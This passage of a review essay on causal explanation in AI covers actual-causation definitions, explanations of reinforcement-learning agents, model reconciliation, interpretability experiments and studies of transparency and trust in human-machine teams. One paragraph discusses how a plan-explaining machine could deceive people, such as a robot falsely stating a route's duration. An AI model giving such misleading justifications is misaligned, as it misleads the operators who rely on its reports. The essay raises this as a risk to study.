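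Halpern and Pearl's definition, which they first published in 2001, handles such cases. It has gone through two revisions, and the simplest version comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. It applies within a structural causal model, where equations give the value of each variable in terms of its causes. A fact, or several facts taken together, is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

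- AC1: The fact and the event both happened.
- AC2: The event would not have happened if the fact had been different and certain other variables (possibly none) had kept the values they actually had.
- AC3: The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets AC2.

In symbols, AC2 requires some other value x′ for the cause X, and some set of variables W with actual values w, such that

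[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

In words, if X had the value x′ while W stayed at w, the event φ would not occur.

In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, yet most people would call her throw the cause. AC2 gives the same result. Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle, and if you hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Holding facts fixed in this way does not make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit.

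For the drone with both a low battery and a threat, the cause depends on how its software works. If the software checks for both conditions at once, the drone would still return home if only one of them were changed, so the cause is the pair, and the low battery is only part of it. Under the two earlier versions of the definition, each condition would have been a cause by itself. If the software instead checks the battery first and looks for threats only when the battery is fine, the threat check did not send the drone home. If you hold that fact fixed and charge the battery, the drone flies on, so the low battery is the cause and the threat isn't.

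An engineer who leaves the order of the checks out of the model will therefore get a different answer. Halpern accepts this because people who put a mechanism into a model evidently care about it. Halpern also knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is the right one, and so tries only to show that a definition is useful.

The definition still gives some odd results. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes Bob in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by typing a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the older definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion because he could have stayed and typed the right code. The paper's more general definition can make the answer depend on what Bob would actually have typed. It also allows beliefs to be causes, which helps explain why a drone turned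 back when its software mistook a flock of birds for a threat. For a simple program, engineers can do much the same by adding a variable for what the software detected.

### What the listener doesn't know

A true statement of a cause may explain nothing to the person who hears it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, borrow an example about Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. Someone who already knows that he worked with asbestos for years learns nothing from being told so, but may need to hear that asbestos causes cancer. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer but doesn't know about his job needs to be told that he worked with it.

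Their definition starts from the set of situations that the listener considers possible. A fact explains an event to that listener if:

- the event happened in all of those situations
- the fact is enough to cause the event in every one of those situations where the fact is true
- no smaller part of the fact would do
- the listener thinks the fact might be true and might be false

An operator who knows the drone's rules and sees it return can infer that the battery was low, there was a threat, or both. "The battery was low" and "there was a threat" therefore both qualify as explanations. Working motors also caused the return, but they fail the last condition because the operator already knows they worked from seeing the drone fly home. The low battery fails it too if the display already shows it. An operator who sees this display may still not know the rule that a low battery sends the drone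 home, and Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include such rules.

They also allow partial explanations, scored by the probability that the stated fact was the cause, given that it is true. Suppose the drone explains its return by reporting a headwind. If headwinds caused nine in ten of the returns that happened in a headwind, and threats caused the rest, the explanation scores 0.9. A machine can use this score to decide whether a short answer is good enough. Defining the set of possible situations is the hard part, because the machine has to estimate what the operator knows.

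### What people ask for

Halpern and Pearl judged their definitions largely by intuition and examples. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) instead draws on over 250 publications to review what philosophers and psychologists have found about everyday explanations. One major finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind.

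The cause a machine should state depends on which alternative the operator has in mind. "My battery was low" explains why a drone came back instead of flying on, but not why it came all the way back instead of landing at a nearer pad. To answer the second question, the drone should report that the nearer pad was occupied. *Explainable AI* (2017) describes contrast as an opportunity for designers, because the machine only has to find the difference between two cases and can ignore every cause they share. But people often leave the alternative unstated, and then the machine has to guess it.

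According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could account for them even if they were. A designer does not need to settle this dispute, because on either view a drone fails its operator if it explains its action by comparison with a different alternative from the one the operator asked about.

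Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two from a chain that may have no obvious end, and biases affect which ones they pick. They are dissatisfied with statistics given without a cause, so "drones return on 28% of flights" would be a poor answer to "why did it return?" This finding is about what people accept as an explanation, and an operator deciding whether to send a second drone may still need the probability.

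### Causal models of a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The resulting policy maps situations to actions without including reasons for them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) generated reasons for the actions of an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack each other.

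The researchers began with an action influence graph, a causal model in which each arrow is tied to an action. For example, the number of workers affects the number of supply depots, but only when the agent builds a depot. They drew the arrows by hand for nine variables and four actions. A program then learned the equations by recording the state of the game before and after each of the agent's actions during training, and fitting a regression for the arrows tied to that action.

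To answer a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the variables that earn rewards. It reports only the first and last links, which give the action's immediate effect and its goal, because a long chain could overwhelm the listener. For a "why not" question, it also simulates the action the person expected and reports where the two chains differ.

At one point in the game, the agent has one supply depot and builds another, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The program works out that barracks would have been the right choice if the agent had three depots, and contrasts that with the one it has. It then answers that building a depot is more desirable because the agent will have more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The answer leaves out the number three, which a teammate would need to predict when the agent will switch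 to barracks.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, split into four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing, and three of the groups could read explanations of its actions. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know".

| Explanations | Average score out of 16 |
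|---|---|
| Causal, short version | 10.9 |
| Causal, detailed version | 10.2 |
| Only which variable the action was likely to increase | 9.0 |
| None | 8.5 |

The short causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the single variable (p = 0.034), while the detailed ones did not. The gain was useful but limited, and even the best group scored far below 16. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people without explanations had learned very little from watching. The explanations made no significant difference to trust.

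A deeper problem is that the graph describes the game, not the agent's policy. It shows what each action achieves, and the program is built on the assumption that the agent acts to achieve those effects. If the agent built depots out of habit left over from training, the program would still give a sensible goal as the reason. Madumal and colleagues checked for this by using the equations to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were correct about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method can't handle.

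Someone also has to supply the graph, which took an expert in 2019. A current language model could probably draft one for a familiar game, but people would still have to test the arrows against data.

CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning) models the agent's choices instead. Charles River Analytics, an American company, developed it under a contract worth nearly $8 million from DARPA's explainable-AI programme. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes a version for StarCraft II, in which a person or an AI commands a squad of marines defending a base. The explanations appear in a review after each episode.

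CAMEL first turns the raw game data into variables that people can understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. From several hundred recorded episodes, it learns a probability model that connects these variables to the agent's actions. To explain an action, it searches for a change in the variables that would have led the model to predict a different action. For example, the explanation might be that the agent would have moved to location A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. This explanation includes the kind of threshold that the answer about barracks lacked.

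The model was over 99% accurate on data it had not seen in training, but its counterfactuals could still be wrong. Suppose that whenever many enemies appeared in the top half of the screen, the squad was also low on health. The agent might respond only to the squad's health, and a model that used the number of enemies would predict its actions just as well. Changing the number of enemies and running the agent again could reveal the mistake. More records of the same kind couldn't, for the same reason that logs of paired drones can't show whether one copies the other.

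Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates* reports that players given CAMEL's explanations formed more accurate mental models of the agent and scored higher. The company gives no figures, so this is weaker evidence than the study by Madumal and colleagues.

### Correcting the person's model

Both methods explain an agent to a listener about whom they assume nothing. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the listener. A plan puzzles people, on their account, when it isn't the best plan according to their own model of the task. The machine should therefore look for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that makes its plan the best one. If C(plan) is the cost of the plan in the corrected model and C* is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model, the corrections are sufficient when

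C(plan) = C*

Suppose a supply robot has to reach a squad. The soldiers' map shows four routes: a ford (30 minutes), a bridge (40 minutes), a ridge (50 minutes) and a forest trail (70 minutes). The robot has found that the ford is too deep, the bridge is down and a rockfall blocks the forest trail, so it takes the ridge. The table shows how the soldiers' view changes with what the robot tells them.

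| What the robot tells the soldiers | Best route on their corrected map | Does the ridge now make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ford, 30 minutes | No |
| The ford is too deep | Bridge, 40 minutes | No |
| The bridge is down | Ford, 30 minutes | No |
| The ford is too deep and the bridge is down | Ridge, 50 minutes | Yes |
| All three facts | Ridge, 50 minutes | Yes, but the rockfall was unnecessary |

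The smallest sufficient explanation consists of two facts. Both are causes in Halpern and Pearl's sense, since the robot would have taken another route if either had been false. If a soldier asks only why the robot didn't use the ford, one fact is enough.

Finding the smallest set of corrections can take a long time. Three differences between the models give eight possible sets, and ten give 1,024. In one of the test problems, which involved stacking blocks, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Computers are faster now, but the number of sets still doubles with each added difference. The benefit of the search is a short explanation. In a set of problems about a planetary rover, one or two corrections were always enough, even though the models differed in ten ways.

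A minimal explanation can also stop working when the person learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking in its arm automatically makes it crouch. If someone wonders why it tucks in its arm, it can explain that moving requires this. But if they later learn that moving also requires crouching, they will expect a separate crouch, and the plan will look wrong again. A more durable explanation is that moving requires crouching and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch. In the rover problems, such explanations took at least 33 minutes to find, compared with less than two for minimal ones.

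More worryingly, the method searches for whatever makes the plan look right, and the only rule against lying is that every correction must match the machine's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a machine without this rule could deceive people. For example, the supply robot could falsely tell the soldiers that the ridge takes 25 minutes, which would justify the route more briefly than the truth does. Even with the rule, a robot that has misjudged the ford will pass its mistake on to the soldiers.

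Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues ran the first test with people in a 2018 study with the same main title. In one part, 22 people played a rescue robot and marked corrections on a teammate's outdated map to show that their route was the best. Twelve of them got no further instructions, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The other 10 had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly found the smallest sufficient set of differences. The first group's results fit poorly with Miller's finding that people naturally select a few causes, although the maps were small and nobody was in a hurry.

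In the other part, 27 people played a commander who had to judge whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged correctly. But the study had no comparison group without access to explanations, so we can't tell from it how much the explanations helped.

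A robot can avoid explaining by doing what people expect, but doing so raised the cost of its plans. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. People still asked for an explanation of these plans about a third of the time.

Later work has questioned the goal of a single smallest explanation. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), several explanations can be equally small, and users value some more than others. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous quantities, such as fuel, no algorithm can always find the best plan. The machine then can't check whether its plan is the best one in the person's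 model, and has to use a weaker standard.

The original method also assumed that the machine had a full copy of the person's model, in the same format as its own. Language models have made this less necessary. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, worked with a robot arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. The user asks in ordinary words why the robot can't do something. A language model infers what the user must be assuming, and compares it with the robot's records in four steps:

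1. Does the robot know this kind of object? If not, that is the explanation.
2. Can it in fact do what the user asked about? If so, it tells the user.
3. Has it located such an object in the scene? If not, it reports this.
4. Is a precondition missing, such as having a bottle in its grip before it pours? If so, it names the precondition. Otherwise it reports that nobody has trained it for the action.

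When a user asks about a "greenish cup", for example, the language model matches the phrase to the robot's entry for a green mug, finds that the robot has not located one, and tells the user. The method needs records with recognisable English names, and it gives explanations only when the user asks. A wrong match would produce a confident explanation about the wrong object.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) lets either the human or the robot start the conversation, because neither is likely to begin with a complete model. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses the language model only for translation. The language model turns the user's question into a formal query, specialised planning software computes the explanation, and the language model puts the result into plain words. This ties the explanation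 to the software that made the plan, if the translation is accurate.

### Experiments on a neural network

Planning software has a model that a program can search. A neural network has only numbers that nobody chose individually, but engineers can change one thing, run the network again, and see whether its output changes. They can therefore test a cause directly instead of inferring it from records, as CAMEL does.

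Suppose a network uses a camera picture to decide whether the drone should go on, and the drone turned back when the picture showed smoke, a truck and some trees. An engineer paints out the smoke and runs the network on the altered picture. If the network now chooses to go on, the drone would not have turned back without the smoke. The test requires a copy of the network and the original picture, but no hand-drawn graph.

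Testing every part of the picture takes many runs. If the engineer divides it into 100 squares, covering them one at a time takes 100 runs, and covering every pair takes another 4,950. Pairs matter because the picture may show two plumes of smoke, either of which would have been enough to produce the same result. Covering only one plume then doesn't change the result, just as charging the battery doesn't when there is also a threat.

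A grey patch may look unlike anything in the network's training data, so the patch itself, rather than the missing smoke, could have changed the output. Filling the gap with realistic sky avoids this problem, but the result then depends on what the engineer chose to put there. The engineer learns why the drone turned back at smoke rather than at sky, but the operator may have had a different contrast in mind.

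Engineers can also intervene, in Pearl's sense, inside the network. They run it on two pictures that are identical except that only one shows smoke, and record its internal activity each time. Then they rerun the picture without smoke, but replace the activity in one part of the network with the activity recorded from the smoky picture. If the network now chooses to turn back, that part carries information that can trigger a return. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used a related technique in 2022 to find the parts a language model relies on to recall facts.

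By 2025, researchers could trace several steps of a model's reasoning in this way. A team at Anthropic studied how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model had identified the state as a step toward naming the capital.

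Such experiments require access to the inside of the network, which customers who use a company's model over the internet usually don't have. They can also miss causes. If engineers switch off one part and another takes over its work, the output stays the same, just as the bottle would have shattered without Suzy. People also have to work out what the part they have found represents, since nothing in the network labels it "Texas" or "smoke".

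The Anthropic team also needed a few hours to understand the traces for prompts of only a few dozen words, and its method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. These limits may be acceptable in an accident investigation, but an operator whose drone has just turned back is more likely to ask the onboard language model, which can answer in seconds without having run any of these tests.

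## Do explanations improve awareness and team performance in experiments?

Since about 2014, researchers have had people work with simulated drones, robots and power plants, and have varied how much these people could see of what the machine was doing and why. The extra information often helps people decide when to follow a machine's advice. It improves awareness and team performance less consistently, and in several experiments people did worse with more information. It is also hard to tell whether the machine's reasons helped, or only the facts that came with them.

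### Judging an agent's plan

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an early experiment in which college students defended a base with several uncrewed vehicles. A software agent suggested which vehicles to send and by which routes, and the students decided whether to follow its advice, which was sometimes wrong. The displays followed Chen's transparency levels. The simplest showed only the plan, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also included predictions and their uncertainty. The table shows the gain from each addition, as quoted by the National Academies.

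| Added to the display | Following good advice | Rejecting bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +11% | +12% |
| Predictions and uncertainty | +2% | +14% |

Seeing the agent's reasoning helped the students whether its advice was good or bad, while seeing predictions and uncertainty helped almost only when the agent was wrong. Neither addition slowed the students down or raised their reported workload.

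Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display and added information about uncertainty separately from predictions. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, people again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took longer to respond. Tatasciore and colleagues also found that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately.

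Selkowitz and colleagues measured awareness directly, whereas the experiments above measured decisions. They used the robot mule that carries an infantry squad's supplies. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot, and answered factual questions about it. Each participant used four displays. Adding predictions to a display of the robot's status and reasons improved participants' understanding of why the robot acted as it did and their forecasts of what it would do next. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. Adding information about uncertainty as well brought no further gain.

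Oddly, predictions rather than reasons improved people's understanding of the robot's reasons, possibly because the reason was shown only as an icon. An icon for "time" may mean little until the display also shows that the robot expects to be late.

### What the reviews found

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments in safety-critical fields and found 17 that met their criteria. Only nine measured situation awareness. Twelve used students or other laypeople, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The results varied with the person's job.

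| The person's job | Studies | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, with mixed results | No change | Better decisions in most studies; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower | Mostly better, with one clear exception |
| Only monitor the agent | 6 | Better or unchanged | Mixed | Rarely measured |

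Transparency helped most clearly when people had to judge proposals. Three of the four studies that measured how well people did this found that they became better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. Only one of these studies measured awareness, which improved on SAGAT's factual questions but not on self-ratings, which are the weaker evidence.

Other reviewers have reached different conclusions. According to the National Academies, Christopher Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies and found significant support for transparency as a remedy for being "out of the loop", which means losing track of a task because automation is doing it. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, statistically combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

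These findings are compatible because a count of favourable studies doesn't measure the size of the benefit, and an average over very different tasks can hide a benefit in one of them. The evidence is good enough to recommend showing the reasons for a machine's plans to people who have to approve them, but it doesn't support a general rule that operators should see more information.

### When more information makes things worse

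In Wright and colleagues' convoy study, a reason for changing route ("dense fog ahead") helped people who knew little about the alternative route, but adding the age of the report removed the benefit. This was the first of two experiments, and participants in both had several other tasks to do at the same time.

When people were given only the reason, they were also less complacent, meaning less inclined to accept the agent's suggestions unchecked. They were more complacent, and trusted the agent more, when they were also given the age of the report. The researchers suspect that the age was hard to interpret. For example, someone who reads that a report of fog is an hour old still has to guess whether the fog has cleared.

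Participants in the second experiment had information about both routes. Reasons helped little this time, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

Few of these experiments used professionals. One exception is *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control room simulator. In the first two, crews received displays and spoken messages about what small automatic systems, such as controllers and safety interlocks, were doing. With this information, the crews responded faster to problems, detected more of them and found the work less complex.

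In the third experiment, an automatic agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays listed its past, current and upcoming actions. With the displays, the crews detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked information less often, and their awareness, workload and task success were no better. van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not monitor both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. More capable agents could make this problem worse, because operators have more to follow when a machine does more. But the experiments differed in both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so they can't show which mattered.

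The evidence on workload is mixed too. Only two of the 17 studies in van de Merwe's review found that transparency increased workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, people reported more "physical" effort, perhaps because they had more text to read. Studies by Helldin and by Kunze, outside that group, also found that information about uncertainty raised workload. Added workload may not always show up in people's ratings. In Stowers's experiment, participants rated their workload no higher with the fullest display, but they took longer to decide.

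### More awareness and slower work

If explanations improve awareness, and awareness improves performance, explanations should make teams perform better. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested these two links separately in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, using a software robot that gathers materials for a house in Minecraft. The robot chose its actions using a small decision tree. Participants saw no explanation, a short phrase giving the tree's current output, or the whole tree with the active branch highlighted.

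In the first study, 48 people watched recorded gameplay that paused every two minutes for questions on all three levels of awareness. Explanations made no difference to perception, because everyone could already see the robot's view of the game. The phrase and the tree both improved comprehension. Only the tree significantly improved projection, which included questions about what the robot would do if conditions were different. This is expected because, unlike the phrase, the tree gives the conditions for each action.

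In the second study, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house with the robot as quickly as they could. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built it alone. Novices finished faster with the phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and also slower when the display included the robot's estimate of what they were doing as well as its own rules.

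The tree therefore gave people the best awareness in one study but did not make anyone faster in the other. Paleja and colleagues think the experts already knew roughly what a helpful robot would do, so reading about it only slowed them down. However, the groups were small, and the researchers decided to split participants this way only after seeing the data. The tree might have helped more in a task where a wrong forecast had serious consequences. Participants rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, so researchers relying only on a survey would have recommended the tree.

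In a more recent experiment, reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators respond to lights, tune a radio, track a target and manage fuel at the same time. Software estimated their workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate crossed an upper threshold, the software either took over a task or suggested that the pilot hand one over. In half of the sessions, a panel showed the estimate and the thresholds and gave the pilots some control over the software's decisions.

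The panel gave pilots a kind of causal explanation that many displays lack, showing what had triggered a takeover and how far the estimate would have to fall to reverse it. The report's summary says that the panel increased workload, harmed multitasking, and lowered comprehension and projection. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend hiding it by default, but their own averages conflict with that summary.

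| Average over both kinds of handover | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Comprehension, out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection, out of 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Only the fall in comprehension matches the summary. Projection more than doubled with the panel, and multitasking improved. Either these averages or the summary must be wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence against transparency.

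The results on who controls the handover are more consistent. Comprehension averaged 0.84 when pilots decided whether to hand over a task and 0.64 when the software took it, a larger difference than the panel made. One of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated, and pilots are more likely to remember a switch they made themselves.

### Explaining where the machine fails

Some newer studies test explanations of a machine's weaknesses instead of its individual decisions. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict incomes with an AI system's help and found that information about the system's performance improved their results. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in a task where conditions kept changing. An operator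 can learn this kind of information before the work starts, so it needn't compete with the task for attention.

People may also need practice with feedback to benefit from explanations. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same studies. The few that gave people feedback tended to find that the combination did better than either alone, especially when the system also gave explanations. This compares different experiments, so something other than feedback could account for the result. But it makes sense that people can't learn which explanations to believe if they never find out whether they or the system was right.

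In *Imperfections of XAI*, an experiment with 136 people, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) found that imperfect explanations affected how well the human and the AI system performed together. Studies that use only correct explanations may therefore be a poor guide to how a real system will perform.

### Reasons or just more facts?

All 17 studies in van de Merwe's review added transparency in layers, with each display keeping what the previous one showed. If people do better with the fullest display, the cause could be the information about status, reasons, predictions or uncertainty. Comparing displays that differ by one layer narrows this down, as Mercado's experiment did for reasoning. Even then, a reason usually contains a fact about the situation, and that fact may be useful whether or not it influenced the machine.

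Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, came closer to separating the parts. They put 64 students in a driving simulator with a car that braked automatically for hazards. About a second before it braked, a voice gave one of three messages or said nothing:

- what the car was doing ("Car is braking")
- why ("Obstacle ahead")
- both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead")

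Drivers who heard only what the car was doing went off the road edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. When the message didn't mention braking, adding "Obstacle ahead" made no difference. The message that gave both what and why produced the safest driving but also the most negative feelings. Of the six driving measures, only road edge excursions showed a significant effect (p < 0.01). If the messages had no effect, at least one of six independent measures would reach that level about 6% of the time.

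The result can't show that drivers benefited from a causal explanation of the car's behavior, because "Obstacle ahead" also alerted them to an obstacle, as a passenger shouting the same words would have. Wright's message about fog has the same ambiguity. The reason helped much less when participants already had information about both routes, which suggests that much of its value in the first experiment came from the information it gave about the road.

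In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested whether information about a situation helps people when an AI system doesn't explain its advice. Ninety people decided whether a probe should land on Mars, with advice from such a system. Some saw only charts of the proposed landing, while others also saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. With this extra information, people's own decisions matched the system's more often, even before they knew what it had decided.

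Other studies have varied the reasons themselves, with mixed results. In the second nuclear experiment, operators rated their awareness higher when spoken messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. But these were self-ratings, and the messages explained equipment failures rather than the automation's behaviour. In another study in van de Merwe's review, a robot reported the obstacles it saw and how it was turning, and in one version added that it turned "in order to avoid a collision". The addition didn't improve awareness, perhaps because participants didn't need that information.

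Paleja's comparison of the phrase with the tree is the best test of causal content here because it concerns the machine's own rules. But the tree took longer to read than the phrase, so the comparison can't separate the effect of causal content from that of length. Madumal's StarCraft study is similar and found that causal explanations helped people predict an agent's actions, but its participants only watched.

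### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would give everyone the same facts and vary only what they know about the agent's reasons. Suppose participants guide a convoy, and an agent recommends the east road. Everyone can see that the main road has fog and roadworks and that the convoy is low on fuel. The researchers divide participants into three groups.

| Group | Briefing before the mission | Message during the mission |
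|---|---|---|
| Facts | How to read the map | "Take the east road. The map shows current conditions on both of the roads." |
| Reason | How to read the map | "Take the east road because of fog. Without it, I'd choose the main road." |
| Rules | When the agent changes route | The same as for the facts group |

The messages are about equally long, so reading time can't explain a difference. The fog then lifts while the roadworks remain, and participants predict the agent's next recommendation. Of the three groups, only the facts group can't tell which condition mattered. Sometimes the agent would also rely on an old report of fog after a newer one had shown a clear road. People who know that fog decides the route are more likely to catch this mistake.

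If the reason group does better than the facts group, causal content helps. If the rules group does as well as the reason group, people need causal knowledge but don't have to get it from a teammate during the work. The researchers could also change the agent's rules halfway through without announcing it, so that the rules group's briefing is out of date. Explanations during the mission should then matter more. This would test the narrower version of Lawless's claim, that teammates need explanations when their knowledge of each other is missing or out of date.

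Experiments would need larger groups than is usual in this field. Researchers need about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. Koo's groups had 16 people each, which gives just over a one in four chance of detecting a difference that size.

### Awareness of the machine is not shared awareness

Most of these experiments measured what the person knew about the machine or the situation, but shared awareness also depends on what information the machine has. For example, a convoy agent may avoid a repaired bridge because its map still shows the bridge as damaged. An operator may understand this and score well on questions about the agent, but the agent still has no record of the repair.

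Srivastava and colleagues tried to measure shared awareness by comparing the person's judgement with the AI system's before either had seen the other's. Agreement on the landing was mostly between 60% and 85% without the extra information about conditions on Mars, and between 80% and 95% with it. Random guesses between two options would agree about half the time, so the 60% to 85% range is less impressive than it looks.

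Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the measure was crude. Because the system was always right, agreeing with it was the same as answering correctly, so people who simply understood the task better would appear to share more awareness. The system's answers were also fixed in advance, so it could not learn from the person. And two teammates can agree on a decision for different reasons. If one wants to cancel because of a dust storm and the other because of the angle of entry, they will disagree once the storm clears.

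Researchers could measure shared awareness better by asking both teammates the same factual questions, comparing their answers with each other and with the truth, and counting only the facts both need to know. They would also have to repeat the test, because a single session reveals little about an agent that works for hours or changes between sessions. Lou and colleagues describe earlier work on explanation as "tool-centric and episodic". Language-model agents make such a test easier to run, because researchers can pause the work and question the agent as they would a person. They would still need to check its answers against its records, since an agent can give the right answer about the bridge and still plan its route with the old map.

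## Do explanations help people trust a machine as much as it deserves?

A person who understands what a machine is doing still has to decide whether to rely on it. A soldier may know that the supply robot took the ridge route because it measured 60 cm of water at the ford, and still wonder whether the measurement is accurate. Explanations are supposed to help by showing people when the machine's reasoning is sound, but in most experiments they have mainly made people more willing to accept the machine's advice, whether or not it was right.

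### Trust and capability

Most researchers start from the account of trust in a long review, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and one can occur without the other, as when a pilot trusts the autopilot but has no time to switch it on.

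Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and tends to lead to misuse, which is relying on automation too much. Distrust falls short of that capability and tends to lead to disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley described both behaviours in 1997. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

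Trust that is right on average can still be wrong in a particular case, so Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to the right part of the machine and changes with the situation. Suppose a robot measures water depth well by day and badly at night, but follows paths well at any hour. A soldier whose trust in the measurements drops only slightly after dark has poor resolution. A soldier who also stops trusting the robot to follow paths has poor specificity.

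Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust:

- **Performance** is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

Although a track record shows a machine's performance and a causal explanation mainly describes its process, people can reason from one of these grounds for trust to the other. A soldier who learns that the robot judges depth with an ordinary camera can infer that it will do badly in the dark, even if nobody has tried it there. Lee and See also cite evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance, and that a small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large, constant one. It therefore seems to matter whether people know how a machine fails,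 as well as how often.

### What is it worth to spot the machine's mistakes?

Suppose a machine gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases, and a person working alone gets 70% right. The person sees the machine's answer and either accepts it or rejects it and decides alone. If an explanation leads the person to reject 10 of the 20 wrong answers and only 5 of the 80 right ones, the team gets

75 + (15 × 0.7) = 85.5

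cases right, which is better than either could do alone. The table compares this with other ways of using the machine.

| What the person does | Right answers accepted | Cases decided alone | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the machine | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Accepts every answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects 15 answers at random | 68 | 15 | 78.5 |
| Rejects 10 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 75 | 15 | 85.5 |

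Rejecting the machine's answers helps only if more than three in ten of the rejected answers are wrong, because the person will get three in ten of those cases wrong anyway. The gain also depends on how hard the rejected cases are. If the cases the machine gets wrong are also hard for people, and the person gets only half of the 15 right, the total falls to 82.5.

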